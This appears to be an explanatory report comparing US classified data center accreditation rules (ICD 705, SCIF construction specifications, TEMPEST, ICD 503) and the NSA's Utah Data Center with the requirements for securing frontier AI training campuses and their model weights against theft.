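# Classified Cloud Regions and Intelligence Data Centers as Precedents for Secure AI Compute

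## What accreditation, air gaps and AI training campuses are

A classified data center is a computing site that a government has approved to hold secret information. US intelligence agencies built and own some of these sites, including the Utah Data Center of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Commercial cloud companies built others, as isolated versions of the services they sell to the public. Both kinds interest people who work on the security of artificial intelligence (AI), because the sites that train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, also hold files that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. Governments already have a procedure for approving data centers that hold such files.

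### Sensitive compartmented information and the two approvals

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified intelligence that people may handle only under special access controls and only in approved facilities. To see it, a person needs both a clearance and admission to the particular compartment. An approved facility is called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) and can be a room, a whole building or part of one.

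The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets the governing rules in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), better known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705. Agencies may process, store, use or discuss SCI only in a SCIF that was accredited before its first use. ODNI's companion standard, *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), lists the dangers it addresses: forced entry, covert entry, disclosure to unauthorized people, accidental overhearing or observation, and "compromising emanations", which are stray signals that can reveal to an eavesdropper what a machine is processing. TEMPEST is the US program of standards against these emanations.

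Facility accreditation is the formal decision by a government official that a physical space meets these standards. The head of an intelligence agency makes this decision or delegates it to one named accrediting official. Planning for any SCIF starts with the accrediting official's sponsorship, and the official approves the design before construction starts, so a company cannot build a SCIF on its own initiative and ask for approval afterwards. If the building cannot meet a requirement, the agency head or another designated official may grant a waiver, but the accrediting official may not. A SCIF without waivers must be open to use by the other intelligence agencies, so one building can serve many of them.

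An accredited building can operate as a classified data center only after its computers receive their own approval, called system authorization, under a different directive, ICD 503. The current version, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, dates from October 2024. It defines authorization as a management decision that explicitly accepts a defined level of risk from running a particular system, at a particular level of security, in a specific environment. The authorizing official must be a government employee and is normally the agency's chief information officer. After a separate security assessor examines the system, the official authorizes it, authorizes it with conditions, or refuses. Each system needs separate authorization at each classification level, so approval at Secret does not carry over to Top Secret. To save work, agencies should accept one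 another's assessments of a system or cloud service as far as practical, and test what differs in the new setting.

Accreditation depends mainly on whether walls, alarms and shielding meet a written standard, although the accrediting official also weighs threats. For authorization, a senior official decides how much remaining risk to accept for the sake of the mission. The two decisions also follow different schedules, because a new generation of chips changes the system but may leave the walls untouched.

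The two approvals are easy to confuse, partly because the government has used similar terms for both. Both officials go by the initials AO. Computer systems also used to receive "accreditation", until the 2015 version of ICD 503, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Technology Systems Security Risk Management*, replaced the word with "authorization". In the same year CNSS (2015), the interagency committee that sets security rules for classified US government computers, marked that sense of "accreditation" for deletion from its glossary. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still describes its Top Secret cloud as "accredited" and cites ICD 503. Because that directive covers computer systems, a reader can conclude from such an announcement that the government approved the system. If the cloud holds SCI, the reader can also infer that some official accredited the building, but not how the building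 met the standard or whether it needed waivers.

### Cloud regions and air gaps

A cloud provider rents out computing from its own data centers. A cloud region is a group of those data centers in one geographic area that the provider runs as one service location. According to AWS's *Global infrastructure*, each region contains several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with their own power and network, housed apart from the other zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* describes the zones of a region as up to 60 miles apart, with independent substations and no shared generators or cooling plant, but close enough to copy data between them within a few milliseconds. This separation is meant to keep the other zones running if one has a fire or power failure.

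A cloud region is hard to compare with an AI site because the word "region" doesn't indicate a number of buildings or a total size, and it describes machines that their owner has deliberately spread out.

Every zone in an ordinary AWS region connects to the internet through two transit centers, but an isolated region has no such connection. AWS also separates its regions into groups called partitions. According to AWS's *Partitions*, each partition has its own system for checking identities, login credentials from one do not work in another, and services that copy data between regions cannot copy it across partitions. AWS keeps additional partitions for the Secret and Top Secret levels. For the Top Secret cloud, it also advertises complete physical and network isolation, with round-the-clock support from US citizens who hold clearances. This cloud is isolated from the public, but government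 customers can still reach it over dedicated links from suitable networks of their own.

This separation is usually called an air gap. The CNSS glossary defines the term strictly, as an interface between two systems that are not physically connected and exchange data only manually, under human control. A classified network's air gap separates it from the internet and from all networks of lower classification. The network may still span many buildings and thousands of users, provided that all of them work at its classification level.

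An air gap makes daily work inconvenient. Google sells a version of its cloud that customers run on their own premises with no link back to Google. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how to bring in software. An administrator downloads it on a machine with internet access, copies it to a portable drive, then carries the drive to the isolated system and uploads the files. A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, confirms that nothing changed on the way. The administrator has to bring in the manuals the same way. In a classified facility, each step also requires people with clearances and rules about which drives may enter.

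An air gap stops ordinary remote attacks over the internet, but it does not stop every attack. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal an AI model, including digital access to air-gapped networks, leaked emanations, bribery and tampering with equipment before delivery. The SCIF rules address several of these dangers, which is one reason to consider those rules for AI.

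### AI training campuses and model weights

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart) with the same owner or operator and hardware specialized for AI. "AI training campus" is a narrower term for a site whose specialized chips are networked to train large models.

The chips, called accelerators, sit in servers stacked in racks. In training, each accelerator works on a share of the model or the data and exchanges results with the others, repeatedly, for weeks. A slow link delays every chip waiting on it. Builders therefore pack the racks tightly and join them with very fast copper and optical connections, whereas a cloud region spreads its machines out for safety. Dense racks give off more heat than moving air can easily carry away, so many campuses pipe liquid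 to metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. Power comes from high-voltage lines or on-site generators and passes through substations, transformers and battery systems before it reaches a rack. The pipes and cables have to enter the computer hall through its walls, floor or ceiling, which form the security perimeter in a SCIF.

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will need $32 billion, a plot larger than 450 soccer fields and enough electricity for the population of Seattle. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

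Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND singled out weights because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model: the data, the research and the computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's basic design, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough hardware to run it. In 2024, running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. However, the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so an outgoing copy is easier to notice or block than a stolen document.

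An AI campus holds secret research ideas as well as weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies the same approach to these ideas, which cannot be isolated as a single file and may leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. SCIF standards have covered overheard talk and glimpsed documents from the start, so in this respect they fit AI more closely than it first appears.

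RAND's 2024 study also proposed five security levels for protecting weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and Security Level 5 (SL5) most top-priority operations by the most capable states. SL5 requires a completely isolated network and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and SCI material, and RAND judged that nobody could achieve it at the time. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about defending against the strongest attackers. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Although its requirements are contested, SL5 has become the common target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for it that draw on the SCIF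 rules.

### Measures of size, power and cost

Comparisons between classified sites and AI campuses go wrong easily, because published figures often measure different things under similar names.

A data center's power can be measured as IT load or facility power. IT load is the power for the computers, which Epoch AI counts as servers, network equipment and storage, without cooling and other overhead. Facility power covers the whole site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost of a large AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, while Epoch AI (2025) gives $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. If both prices cover the same spending, a gigawatt of server power corresponds to about 1.5 gigawatts of facility power. Comparing a classified site's facility power with an AI campus's IT load would therefore make the campus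 look about a third smaller than it is.

Floor area is also misleading because press reports may give either the total, which includes offices, corridors, loading docks and plant rooms, or only the computer halls, where the racks are. Some reports may instead give the area of the land, as in the soccer-field comparison for Abilene. Even hall area is a weak guide to computing capacity, since a rack of accelerators can draw many times the power of a rack of older servers in the same space. Power is a better measure than area when a source gives both.

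Cost comparisons depend on whether the price includes the computers. Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt includes $30 billion for IT hardware. The remaining $14 billion, or $14 million per megawatt, pays for the land, building shell, electrical and mechanical equipment, and labor. A government construction budget that excludes computers is comparable to the $14 billion figure. Comparing it with the full $44 billion would make the classified site look about three times cheaper than it was.

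Build time also needs a defined start and finish. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A classified building may be finished but unusable until it receives both approvals, so measuring only to the ribbon-cutting can understate its build time.

The evidence behind the numbers is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its figures for AI sites come from models of power and cost, which draw on satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Satellites can photograph classified sites too, but the owners of those sites have good reason to keep permits and disclosures out of public view.

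### The question under test

US officials have accredited rooms and buildings for SCI for decades, and ICD 705 replaced an older set of standards from the Director of Central Intelligence. It is unclear whether they, or someone applying their rules, could accredit a campus that trains frontier AI models. The first obstacle is legal, because ICD 705 covers places where agencies handle SCI, and a private company's weights are not intelligence unless the government makes them so. The practical doubts are larger. The 2010 standard sorts facilities by criteria such as whether staff may leave SCI in the open or must lock it in approved containers. It was not written for liquid-cooled halls that draw as much electricity as a city, on sites that go from bare ground to operation in less than two years.

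## What the written rules require of a classified data hall

ICD 705 is only a few pages long and leaves measurements to the documents beneath it. ICS 705-1, ODNI's 2010 standard on physical and technical security, sets out what a SCIF's walls, locks and alarms must achieve. ICS 705-2 covers accreditation and shared use. The *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), from ODNI's National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), gives thicknesses, spacings and response times. A building that follows these specifications satisfies ICS 705-1.

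The specifications are at version 1.5.1, dated July 2021, although some trade publications describe a newer and stricter regime. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, reported that ODNI had overhauled ICD 705 earlier that year and that SCIFs now needed radio shielding built into their walls, ceilings and doors. That report seems to have been premature. In March 2026 a contractors' representative told NISPPAC, the government's advisory committee on industrial security, that a new ICS 705-1 was still to come, according to the committee's minutes (NISPPAC, 2026). *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), a note from the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports that NCSC withdrew its requirement for SCIF compliance plans on May 4, 2026, that version 1.5.1 still governs, and that a revision is coming.

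According to Cushman & Wakefield, no single government-wide deadline for meeting ICD 705 has applied since the May withdrawal. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) does not mention the withdrawal and still gives the end of 2028 as the deadline for all US SCIFs, based on a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence. The requirements below come from version 1.5.1, and the revision will probably be stricter.

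### From sponsor to accreditation

Once a SCIF has a sponsor, NCSC advises builders to agree on security requirements with the accrediting official before anyone draws construction plans, orders materials or signs contracts. A pre-construction checklist can support the request for concept approval. The official approves the design as a concept and again in final form, and also approves a construction security plan.

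A site security manager writes the construction security plan in consultation with the official, who must approve it before the construction contract is awarded. The plan covers the project from start to finish, including who may enter the site, and options for controlling access include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. The manager inspects the work periodically and reports any violation to the official within three business days. ICS 705-1 also restricts a SCIF's drawings, which may need to be classified. Nobody may send or post them on an unprotected computer system or the internet without encryption. Data center developers usually share drawings with many subcontractors and equipment suppliers, so this rule would change how they work.

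Inside the United States, the rules on who may build are fairly loose. US companies must do the work with US persons, a legal category that includes permanent residents. NCSC prefers citizens, and the accrediting official can accept other workers if the security plan sets out safeguards. Construction workers on a new domestic site generally do not need clearances, but those who enter a SCIF already in operation need a clearance or a cleared escort.

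The rules are much stricter abroad. In countries with a high technical threat, only Americans with Top Secret clearances may close up a SCIF's walls, tape its wallboard or paint it. For SCIFs at US diplomatic posts in those countries, cleared Americans may randomly select up to 25 percent of a general shipment of building materials for the SCIF, or more if they can inspect each item. Random selection makes it hard for a foreign intelligence service to know which materials to tamper with. Materials that nobody can inspect must travel under constant escort or in containers that reveal tampering. If the escort loses sight of a shipment, builders must treat it as compromised.

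The chapter on domestic construction has no comparable rules for materials, though an official could add some through the security plan. The construction rules also don't cover the servers, which are a more obvious place to hide a device in a large data center than the wallboard, so they leave out much of what a buyer would worry about. A separate directive, ICD 731 of 2013, covers supply-chain risk and is listed in the Federation of American Scientists' index, *Intelligence Community Directives*.

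Once the building is finished, the Fixed Facility Checklist records its construction, down to how workers fastened the metal mesh in the walls. The accrediting official or a designee reviews and inspects the facility and, if satisfied, accredits it for a particular use. In ICS 705-1's example, a SCIF approved for locked-up storage and unamplified discussion does not automatically qualify for open storage and amplified discussion. Other agencies can request to share the facility once it is accredited. An agency needs a waiver to build above the standard, and must document the risk that justifies doing so. This presumably stops each agency from inventing stricter rules and rejecting other agencies' facilities.

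Adamo Security's *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, a summary by a SCIF contractor, says that accreditations now carry an expiration date where applicable, tied to the contract's estimated completion date. To keep operating past that date, the holder must request an extension at least 30 days before it. Security officials also re-evaluate each SCIF at least every five years. ICD 705 lets a SCIF follow the physical rules in force at its last accreditation until it is re-accredited, when it must meet current rules unless the agency grants a waiver.

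Agencies can also withdraw accreditation. Under ICS 705-1, a SCIF that loses accreditation can regain it one time under its old standards, if less than a year has passed and someone has continuously protected the space at the Secret level. Adamo Security reports that the 2022 revision lets officials consider longer gaps case by case. Accreditation that ends with a contract suits data centers poorly, because an owner expects to use a building for decades and would need a succession of government contracts to keep the same hall accredited.

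### Storage types and a hall of racks

Under ICS 705-1, staff in a closed-storage SCIF must lock all SCI in approved containers, while staff in an open-storage SCIF can leave it out. A continuous-operation SCIF is staffed 24 hours a day, seven days a week.

Closed storage, where classified material is locked in a safe at the end of the day, suits an office with paper files and removable drives. A running server can't be put in a safe, so a hall of racks would normally need approval for open storage or continuous operation. Encrypting the data does not appear to remove that need. NCSC's chapter on aircraft lets crews encrypt SCI instead of locking it up, but the chapter on fixed buildings has no such provision, and servers generally have to decrypt data to work on it.

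Several secret programs can share a hall if it contains compartmented areas, which are controlled spaces inside a SCIF for particular compartments. The strictest type allows storage of tightly controlled material, and anyone with free access to the area must be briefed on every compartment inside. In a data hall, that would include the technicians who replace failed parts. If the surrounding SCIF has open-storage approval, a private office with an access-controlled door gives enough physical protection. The office may not have an independent alarm system. An operator could therefore divide a large hall among programs with modest spending on walls, but would need separately briefed technicians or careful escorting.

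### Walls, floors and ceilings

The perimeter of a SCIF includes its floor and ceiling as well as its walls, doors and windows. ICS 705-1 requires builders to join the walls, floor and ceiling solidly and permanently. A raised floor or false ceiling must not support the walls, and construction above the false ceiling or below the raised floor must visibly show any break-in. Many data halls have raised floors with cables or cooling air underneath, and in these halls the walls must continue down to the true floor. Racks and pipes against the wall would make damage harder to see, so a designer would want to leave room for inspection.

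NCSC suggests three wall types. Wall A is enough for closed storage, continuous operation and open storage that has an extra layer of outer security. It has three layers of five-eighths-inch wallboard on metal or wooden studs 16 inches apart. Two layers go on the inside, with staggered seams, and one on the outside. Sound-absorbing material fills the cavity, and sealant closes the top and bottom. The wall is about five and a half inches thick, and builders finish and paint it from true floor to true ceiling.

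For open storage without an outer layer, builders use Wall B or Wall C. Wall B adds steel mesh on the inner side of the studs, welded every six inches or held by hardened screws or clips. Wall C uses half-inch plywood instead. An existing wall of brick, concrete or cinderblock can also qualify if it is equally substantial.

These walls are lighter than a vault's. The same document includes a vault design, with at least eight inches of reinforced concrete and steel rods six inches apart in both directions, but does not require a vault for ordinary open storage in the United States. Lighter walls make sense because they need to hold only until guards arrive. In the chapters on overseas sites, NCSC treats Walls B and C as the way to get five minutes of protection against forced entry, the same as the domestic response time for open storage without outer security.

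Wall A provides Sound Class 3 protection, but ICS 705-1 requires acoustic protection only for SCIFs where people discuss SCI. An official could declare a rack hall a non-discussion area, which would also relax the requirements for its doors. This would make it easier to use large air ducts, which carry sound well. Staff would then have to hold classified conversations elsewhere, including those about faults in the machines they are working on.

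### Outer security, alarms and guards

A SCIF gets credit for security in depth when outer layers of protection raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach its wall. One layer can be enough, and NCSC's options include a fenced compound with controlled gates, a building with its own access controls, and a contractor compound with a dedicated response force of US persons. The accrediting official has to accept the layer and documents it in the site's records.

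The credit reduces what the SCIF itself needs. An open-storage SCIF without it needs the heavier walls and a five-minute alarm response. With it, the official can allow Wall A and a 15-minute response. Closed storage has a 15-minute limit in either case. A large commercial data center usually has a fence, a staffed gate and controlled doors already, so it would have a reasonable case for the lighter requirements. The 15-minute limit also barely restricts the size of a campus, since a patrol car at 20 miles per hour covers five miles in that time. Guards would still need time to get moving, open the doors and search a hall with long rows of racks.

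ICS 705-1 requires an intrusion detection system that detects unauthorized entry and attempted entry. Its installation must meet UL 2050 Extent 3, a commercial standard from the testing company Underwriters Laboratories. Contractors need a current certificate for the system and must renew it after any change. Renewals could become a nuisance in a hall whose owner often moves racks, because rearranging the rows may block sensors and require changes to the alarm layout. Doors also need alarms, as do windows within 18 feet of the ground or an accessible platform, though most data halls have no windows.

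### Doors, ducts, pipes and cables

Each SCIF has one primary door with an approved combination lock, deadbolt and access control device. The official may allow secondary doors for entry and exit. Doors that serve only as emergency exits need an alarm that is always active and sounds at the door. Fire and life-safety codes still limit how far an occupant can be from an exit, so a very large hall will need more emergency doors than a small one.

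Deliveries need wider openings. NCSC permits roll-up doors of at least 18-gauge steel, about a twentieth of an inch thick, with deadbolts on each side of the door, inside the SCIF. It also permits double doors with an alarm contact on each leaf. Staff have to control the doorway while it is open for a shipment of racks, so the burden depends on how often equipment arrives.

A data hall differs most clearly from an office in its air ducts, whose openings may be several feet across. A vent or duct opening larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a letter sheet, needs permanent bars or grilles unless one of its dimensions is under six inches. Metal sound baffles no more than six inches apart can serve instead. Bars must be steel, at least half an inch in diameter, and welded into a grid with six-inch spacing. A duct that needs such a barrier must also have an access port so that inspectors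 can check the barrier.

The bars would not seriously obstruct cooling. Half-inch bars at six-inch spacing leave about 84 percent of the opening clear, and a designer can compensate with a slightly larger duct or stronger fans. The number of openings is likely to add more expense, since each needs a barrier and an inspection port.

Liquid cooling replaces much of that air with pipes. Under the specifications, pipes count as perimeter penetrations, which builders should keep to a minimum. The bar requirement refers to vents and ducts and does not clearly apply to water pipes, so the accrediting official would have to decide whether very large pipes need bars. Metal pipes and cables can also carry electrical signals out of the building, so the TEMPEST reviewer may call for grounding or a dielectric break, a short section of non-conducting material.

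NCSC also says that electrical utilities should enter a SCIF at a single point, but data center designers often bring in two or more separate feeds so that one accident cannot cut them all. These preferences conflict, though the word "should" leaves the official room to accept a different layout. Builders may install spare conduits for later expansion if they fill and cap them. This would help an owner who expects to add power or network cables with the next generation of chips.

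Another rule bars utilities that serve other spaces from passing through a SCIF, unless the official approves a mitigation. In a building with several separately accredited halls, the pipe to the far hall could not run through the nearer ones without that approval. The designer would otherwise have to put a service corridor around them or enclose the whole group in one SCIF. The rule exempts secure communication lines that pass through a SCIF to an adjacent one via a common wall, floor or ceiling.

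ICS 705-1 requires a technical review of any unclassified telecommunications system brought into a SCIF, which would presumably include a cooling pump controller that sends data on its condition to the manufacturer over the internet. The standard also bars radio transmitters from a SCIF until a competent authority has judged the risk low and the accrediting official has approved them, so the owner would have to check sensors, tools and rack equipment for wireless functions.

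### The TEMPEST review

A Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, a government specialist in compromising emanations, reviews the construction plans and recommends countermeasures. ICS 705-1 says any radio shielding should be installed during the original construction because adding it later costs significantly more. Adding it late would be especially disruptive in a hall with thousands of pipe and cable connections.

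The review does not always lead to shielding, which NCSC requires at the specialist's direction when a SCIF processes information electronically and does not weaken radio signals enough at the boundary of its inspectable space. Inspectable space is the zone around the equipment where eavesdropping is impractical, or where the authorities have the legal power to find and remove an eavesdropping device. Fisher describes a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves), which is true of some SCIFs under version 1.5.1 but not required of all of them.

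A data hall on a large campus could need less shielding than a small downtown office, provided that its owner controls the surrounding land. A SCIF in a shared office building may have an unknown tenant on the other side of the wall, so the wall has to provide nearly all the protection. A data hall in the middle of a controlled site may have hundreds of feet of inspectable space around it. In open air, a signal's power falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, so moving the listener from 50 feet away to 400 feet cuts it to one sixty-fourth.

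Signals lose much less strength along pipes and power lines than through air, so the reviewer looks at metal penetrations separately. A data hall also has far more emitting equipment than an office. The emissions may interfere with one another and confuse an eavesdropper, or they may give a patient eavesdropper more material to work with. The construction rules leave this question to the specialist.

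### One large hall or four smaller ones

The effect of size depends on where the builder draws the perimeter. Four separate square halls of 25,000 square feet each have sides of about 158 feet and need about 2,530 feet of wall in total. One square hall of 100,000 square feet has sides of about 316 feet and needs about 1,265 feet of wall. The following comparison assumes walls 20 feet high.

| | Four halls of 25,000 square feet | One hall of 100,000 square feet |
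|---|---:|---:|
| Total wall length | 2,530 feet | 1,265 feet |
| Wall area | 50,600 square feet | 25,300 square feet |
| Floor and ceiling area | 200,000 square feet | 200,000 square feet |
| Total perimeter surface | 250,600 square feet | 225,300 square feet |
| Primary doors | 4 | 1 |

The single hall halves the wall area but reduces the total perimeter surface by only about 10 percent, because the floor and ceiling have to meet the same standards of force and sound protection as the walls. On a large, low building, the roof has a much larger area than the walls. If the roof is thin metal decking, bringing it up to standard may take more work than all the wallboard. A concrete floor slab is less likely to need extra work.

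The amount of studs, wallboard, sealant, paint and inspection a hall needs grows with the length of its walls. For halls of the same shape, wall length grows with the square root of floor area, so a hall with four times the floor needs only twice the wall. If the builder uses Wall B and welds its mesh at six-inch intervals, each 20-foot stud needs about 40 welds. The single hall then needs about 38,000 welds, and four separate halls need twice as many.

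The amount of ceiling to protect grows in proportion to floor area, as does the space that interior alarm sensors and search teams have to cover. Any radio shielding has to cover the whole enclosure, so its cost in a large hall depends mostly on floor and ceiling area. The requirements for ducts, pipes and cables depend more on the power used inside. Doubling the power of the racks in an existing hall leaves the walls and roof unchanged, but may require roughly twice the cooling pipework and electrical capacity. Deliveries add work throughout the hall's life, particularly when a new generation of servers replaces an old one.

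A single hall is also better for machines that constantly exchange data. Cables between separate SCIFs leave the protected space, so SCI on them needs encryption or a protected cable route. Four halls are easier to renovate, because the owner can empty one and close it off with a barrier while the other three keep running. Construction crews inside a single operating hall would need clearances or escorts, unless the owner built a temporary barrier across it.

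The owner could also put the perimeter around the whole building. The internal walls would then no longer be SCIF perimeter walls, and many pipes between the cooling plant and the racks would stay inside the perimeter, leaving only the outside utility connections to cross it. However, everyone entering the plant rooms would be entering a SCIF, so the people who maintain pumps and transformers would need authorization or escorts too. A tight perimeter around the racks keeps those workers outside but requires more penetrations. Which option is cheaper depends on more than the layout.

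### Size limits, data centers and private owners

ICD 705, ICS 705-1 and the chapters of NCSC's specifications on risk management and fixed-facility construction set no maximum size for a SCIF and contain no special rules for data centers. Project size does affect some administrative choices, such as whether the site security manager works full time. The specifications include separate checklists for aircraft, ships and submarines, but none for data centers. An official would apply the fixed-facility rules to a data hall much as to an office.

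The specifications also apply to prefabricated structures, containers, modular designs and "new or emerging applications and technologies" that may meet the performance standards. NCSC warns that manufacturers may be wrong when they claim a product is ready for accreditation. A company that bought a modular data hall designed to the SCIF rules would still need to get it accredited.

A private company needs an agency to sponsor its data hall, as with any other SCIF. Fisher counts more than 10,000 secure areas in the private sector, including less restricted rooms as well as SCIFs.

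According to NISPPAC, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas since January 2026 if they follow procedures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. These less restricted rooms hold ordinary classified defense information and are easy to confuse with open-storage SCIFs, which hold SCI. The change does not let a company accredit its own SCIF.

### What the texts cannot show

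An accredited data hall may differ from the published specifications even without a waiver. NCSC allows the accrediting official to approve a mitigation, a nonstandard method that protects at least as well as the standard one. Thick concrete or constant staffing, for example, might substitute for a particular wall detail. Some tested equipment, such as the required combination locks, cannot be replaced this way. An outsider can learn from the specifications what level of protection the official should require, but the actual walls could differ considerably from those described.

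Waivers create a larger uncertainty. ICD 705 requires agencies to report them to NCSC within 30 days but not to publish them. Outsiders cannot tell from the rules how many large data halls needed waivers, or for what. A hall could have a waiver for undersized duct protection, which would be evidence that the rules are hard to apply at scale, or for walls stronger than the standard, which might only show that an agency was unusually worried about an attack.

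The threat information behind these decisions is also classified. TEMPEST reviewers use an NSA list of technical threats, and the link between a SCIF's location and its threat level is normally classified too. Two buildings with identical public plans might therefore need different shielding, with no public explanation.

Requirements also vary with local practice. A Northrop Grumman security specialist who chaired an industry working group complained in 2024 that the government had no government-wide policy for implementing ICD 705 and TEMPEST (NISPPAC, 2024). At the March 2026 meeting, an industry representative said that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. The representative also warned that a draft government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk was heading toward rating every scenario "high risk", NISPPAC reported. If officials adopt the tool unchanged, they may require shielding at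 many sites that could have gone without it under the published rules.

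## Data centers built and owned by agencies

Congress funds military construction project by project, and the Department of Defense publishes a form to justify each request. The NSA is part of that department, so the forms for two of its large data centers, in Utah and at Fort Meade in Maryland, are public and give planned power, costs and dates. Both forms require the buildings to be SCIFs, so about fifteen years ago the government was already planning to apply its SCIF rules to computing sites of 60 megawatts or more.

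### Site and contract in Utah

The Utah Data Center occupies 200 acres of Camp Williams, a 28,000-acre National Guard base near Lehi, Utah. Senator Orrin Hatch said that the government chose Utah over 37 other locations, according to KSL's *Utah's $1.5 billion cyber-security center under way*. Hatch had promoted the state's energy costs, internet infrastructure, software industry and closeness to Salt Lake City's airport, but the government may have had other reasons for its choice. Camp Williams also had an advantage as a site for a SCIF, because the government already controlled the surrounding land. A square plot of 200 acres is almost 3,000 feet across, which leaves room for a wide inspectable space around the computers.

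Design began in November 2008. Data Center Dynamics reported that the first plan had two phases and would cost $1.6 billion in total. Phase 1 was to cost $800 million, have 30 megawatts of power and be complete by March 2013. By February 2010 the plan had become a single 65-megawatt project, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2011 Budget Estimates* (2010).

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which manages construction for much of the military, ran the Utah Data Center project for the NSA. Its Baltimore and Sacramento districts handled contracting, design review and project management, according to the NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011). The NSA was to be the lead agency at the site, acting for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

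The Corps first advertised the work in December 2009, in a notice reproduced in HigherGov's *Utah Data Center* (2009). It asked for one team to design and build the center in about 1,100 days and warned that the schedule would be "very aggressive". Nine teams bid, and the Associated Press's *Gov't Whittles Bidders for NSA's Utah Data Center* (2010) reported a shortlist of five in April 2010. On September 24, the Corps chose a joint venture of three construction companies, Balfour Beatty, DPR and Big-D. The NSA had separately hired a Utah state authority to bring utilities to the site, under a contract of up to five years. The official groundbreaking was on January 6, 2011.

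The budget forms list an earlier start, with a construction contract in August 2009 and work from September 2009. These dates are for the first funding increment, and the Corps had not yet advertised the main building, so the dates probably refer to site preparation. Measuring from September 2009 instead of the groundbreaking would add 16 months to the build time.

Congress also spread the payments over several years. The Department of Defense requested $398.4 million for fiscal 2011, $246.4 million for 2012 and $191.4 million for 2013. Subtracting these from the project total leaves about $693 million for the first increment.

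### Floor area and power

The published figures of 1 million and 1.5 million square feet differ because only the larger one includes separate support facilities. The Corps' notice describes a facility of about 1 million square feet, with 100,000 square feet of raised-floor computer space and 900,000 for technical support and administration. Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010) lists another 500,000 square feet of support facilities, including an electrical substation, fuel storage and a visitor control center. The contractor McAlvain's page *Utah Data Center* gives 1.4 million square feet without a breakdown. That figure may include most of the same support buildings.

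The computer space is divided among four halls of 25,000 square feet each, according to James Bamford's 2012 article in Wired. These halls make up a tenth of the main facility, or a fifteenth of the larger total. Offices for the 100 to 200 permanent employees Hatch expected would take up no more than 40,000 of the main facility's other 900,000 square feet, even at a generous 200 square feet per person. Most of the rest presumably holds chillers, generators, batteries and switchgear.

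The budget forms list the 65 megawatts as "technical load" spread across the computer areas, so the figure corresponds to IT load rather than the draw of the whole site. If cooling and other overhead added 30 to 50 percent, the site would draw about 85 to 98 megawatts at full load. The 65-megawatt figure is also a design limit, and the forms don't give actual consumption.

Sixty-five megawatts in 100,000 square feet is an average of 650 watts per square foot. The forms require a chilled-water system for both air-cooled and water-cooled equipment, with the air handlers outside the raised-floor area. They also require floors rated for 1,500 pounds per square foot in the 2010 form and 1,200 in later ones. The plan shows that the NSA was willing to plan for water-cooled computers in a SCIF, but not how the builders protected the points where pipes crossed the perimeter or whether they needed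 a waiver.

### What the Utah cost figures include

Press reports and official documents have put the center's cost at between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. The figures differ mostly because they include different items.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | The main design and construction contract, for which the government eventually committed $1,251.3 million |
| $1.4 billion | Estimated construction cost plus a contingency of about 5 percent, $1,396.6 million |
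| $1.5 billion | The whole construction project, $1,529.5 million, which adds $79.6 million for supervision and $53.2 million for design |
| $1.6 billion | The earlier two-phase plan |
| $1.7 billion | Probably the $1,737.9 million "grand total" on the budget form's summary page |

The contract amount comes from HigherGov's *W912DR10C0094*, a copy of the federal contract record. The $1.7 billion figure is the hardest to interpret. One way to reach it is to use the form's grand total, which adds $208.4 million of "inventory" dated September 2008 to the $1,529.5 million project. The form doesn't explain what the inventory was, and it lists the location as having no data processing capability. Another way is to add to the project amount the $192 million of equipment and utilities that the government planned to pay for from other budgets.

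The most useful figure for comparison with other construction projects is $1,529.5 million, because the budget form itemizes it. This figure excludes the $192 million for equipment and utilities and the $66.8 million for planning and design, and its itemized costs include no line for computers.

Electrical systems account for $648.8 million, or 49 percent of the estimated construction cost before contingency and fees. Mechanical systems, mainly cooling, account for another $215.2 million, and the building shells for $56.4 million.

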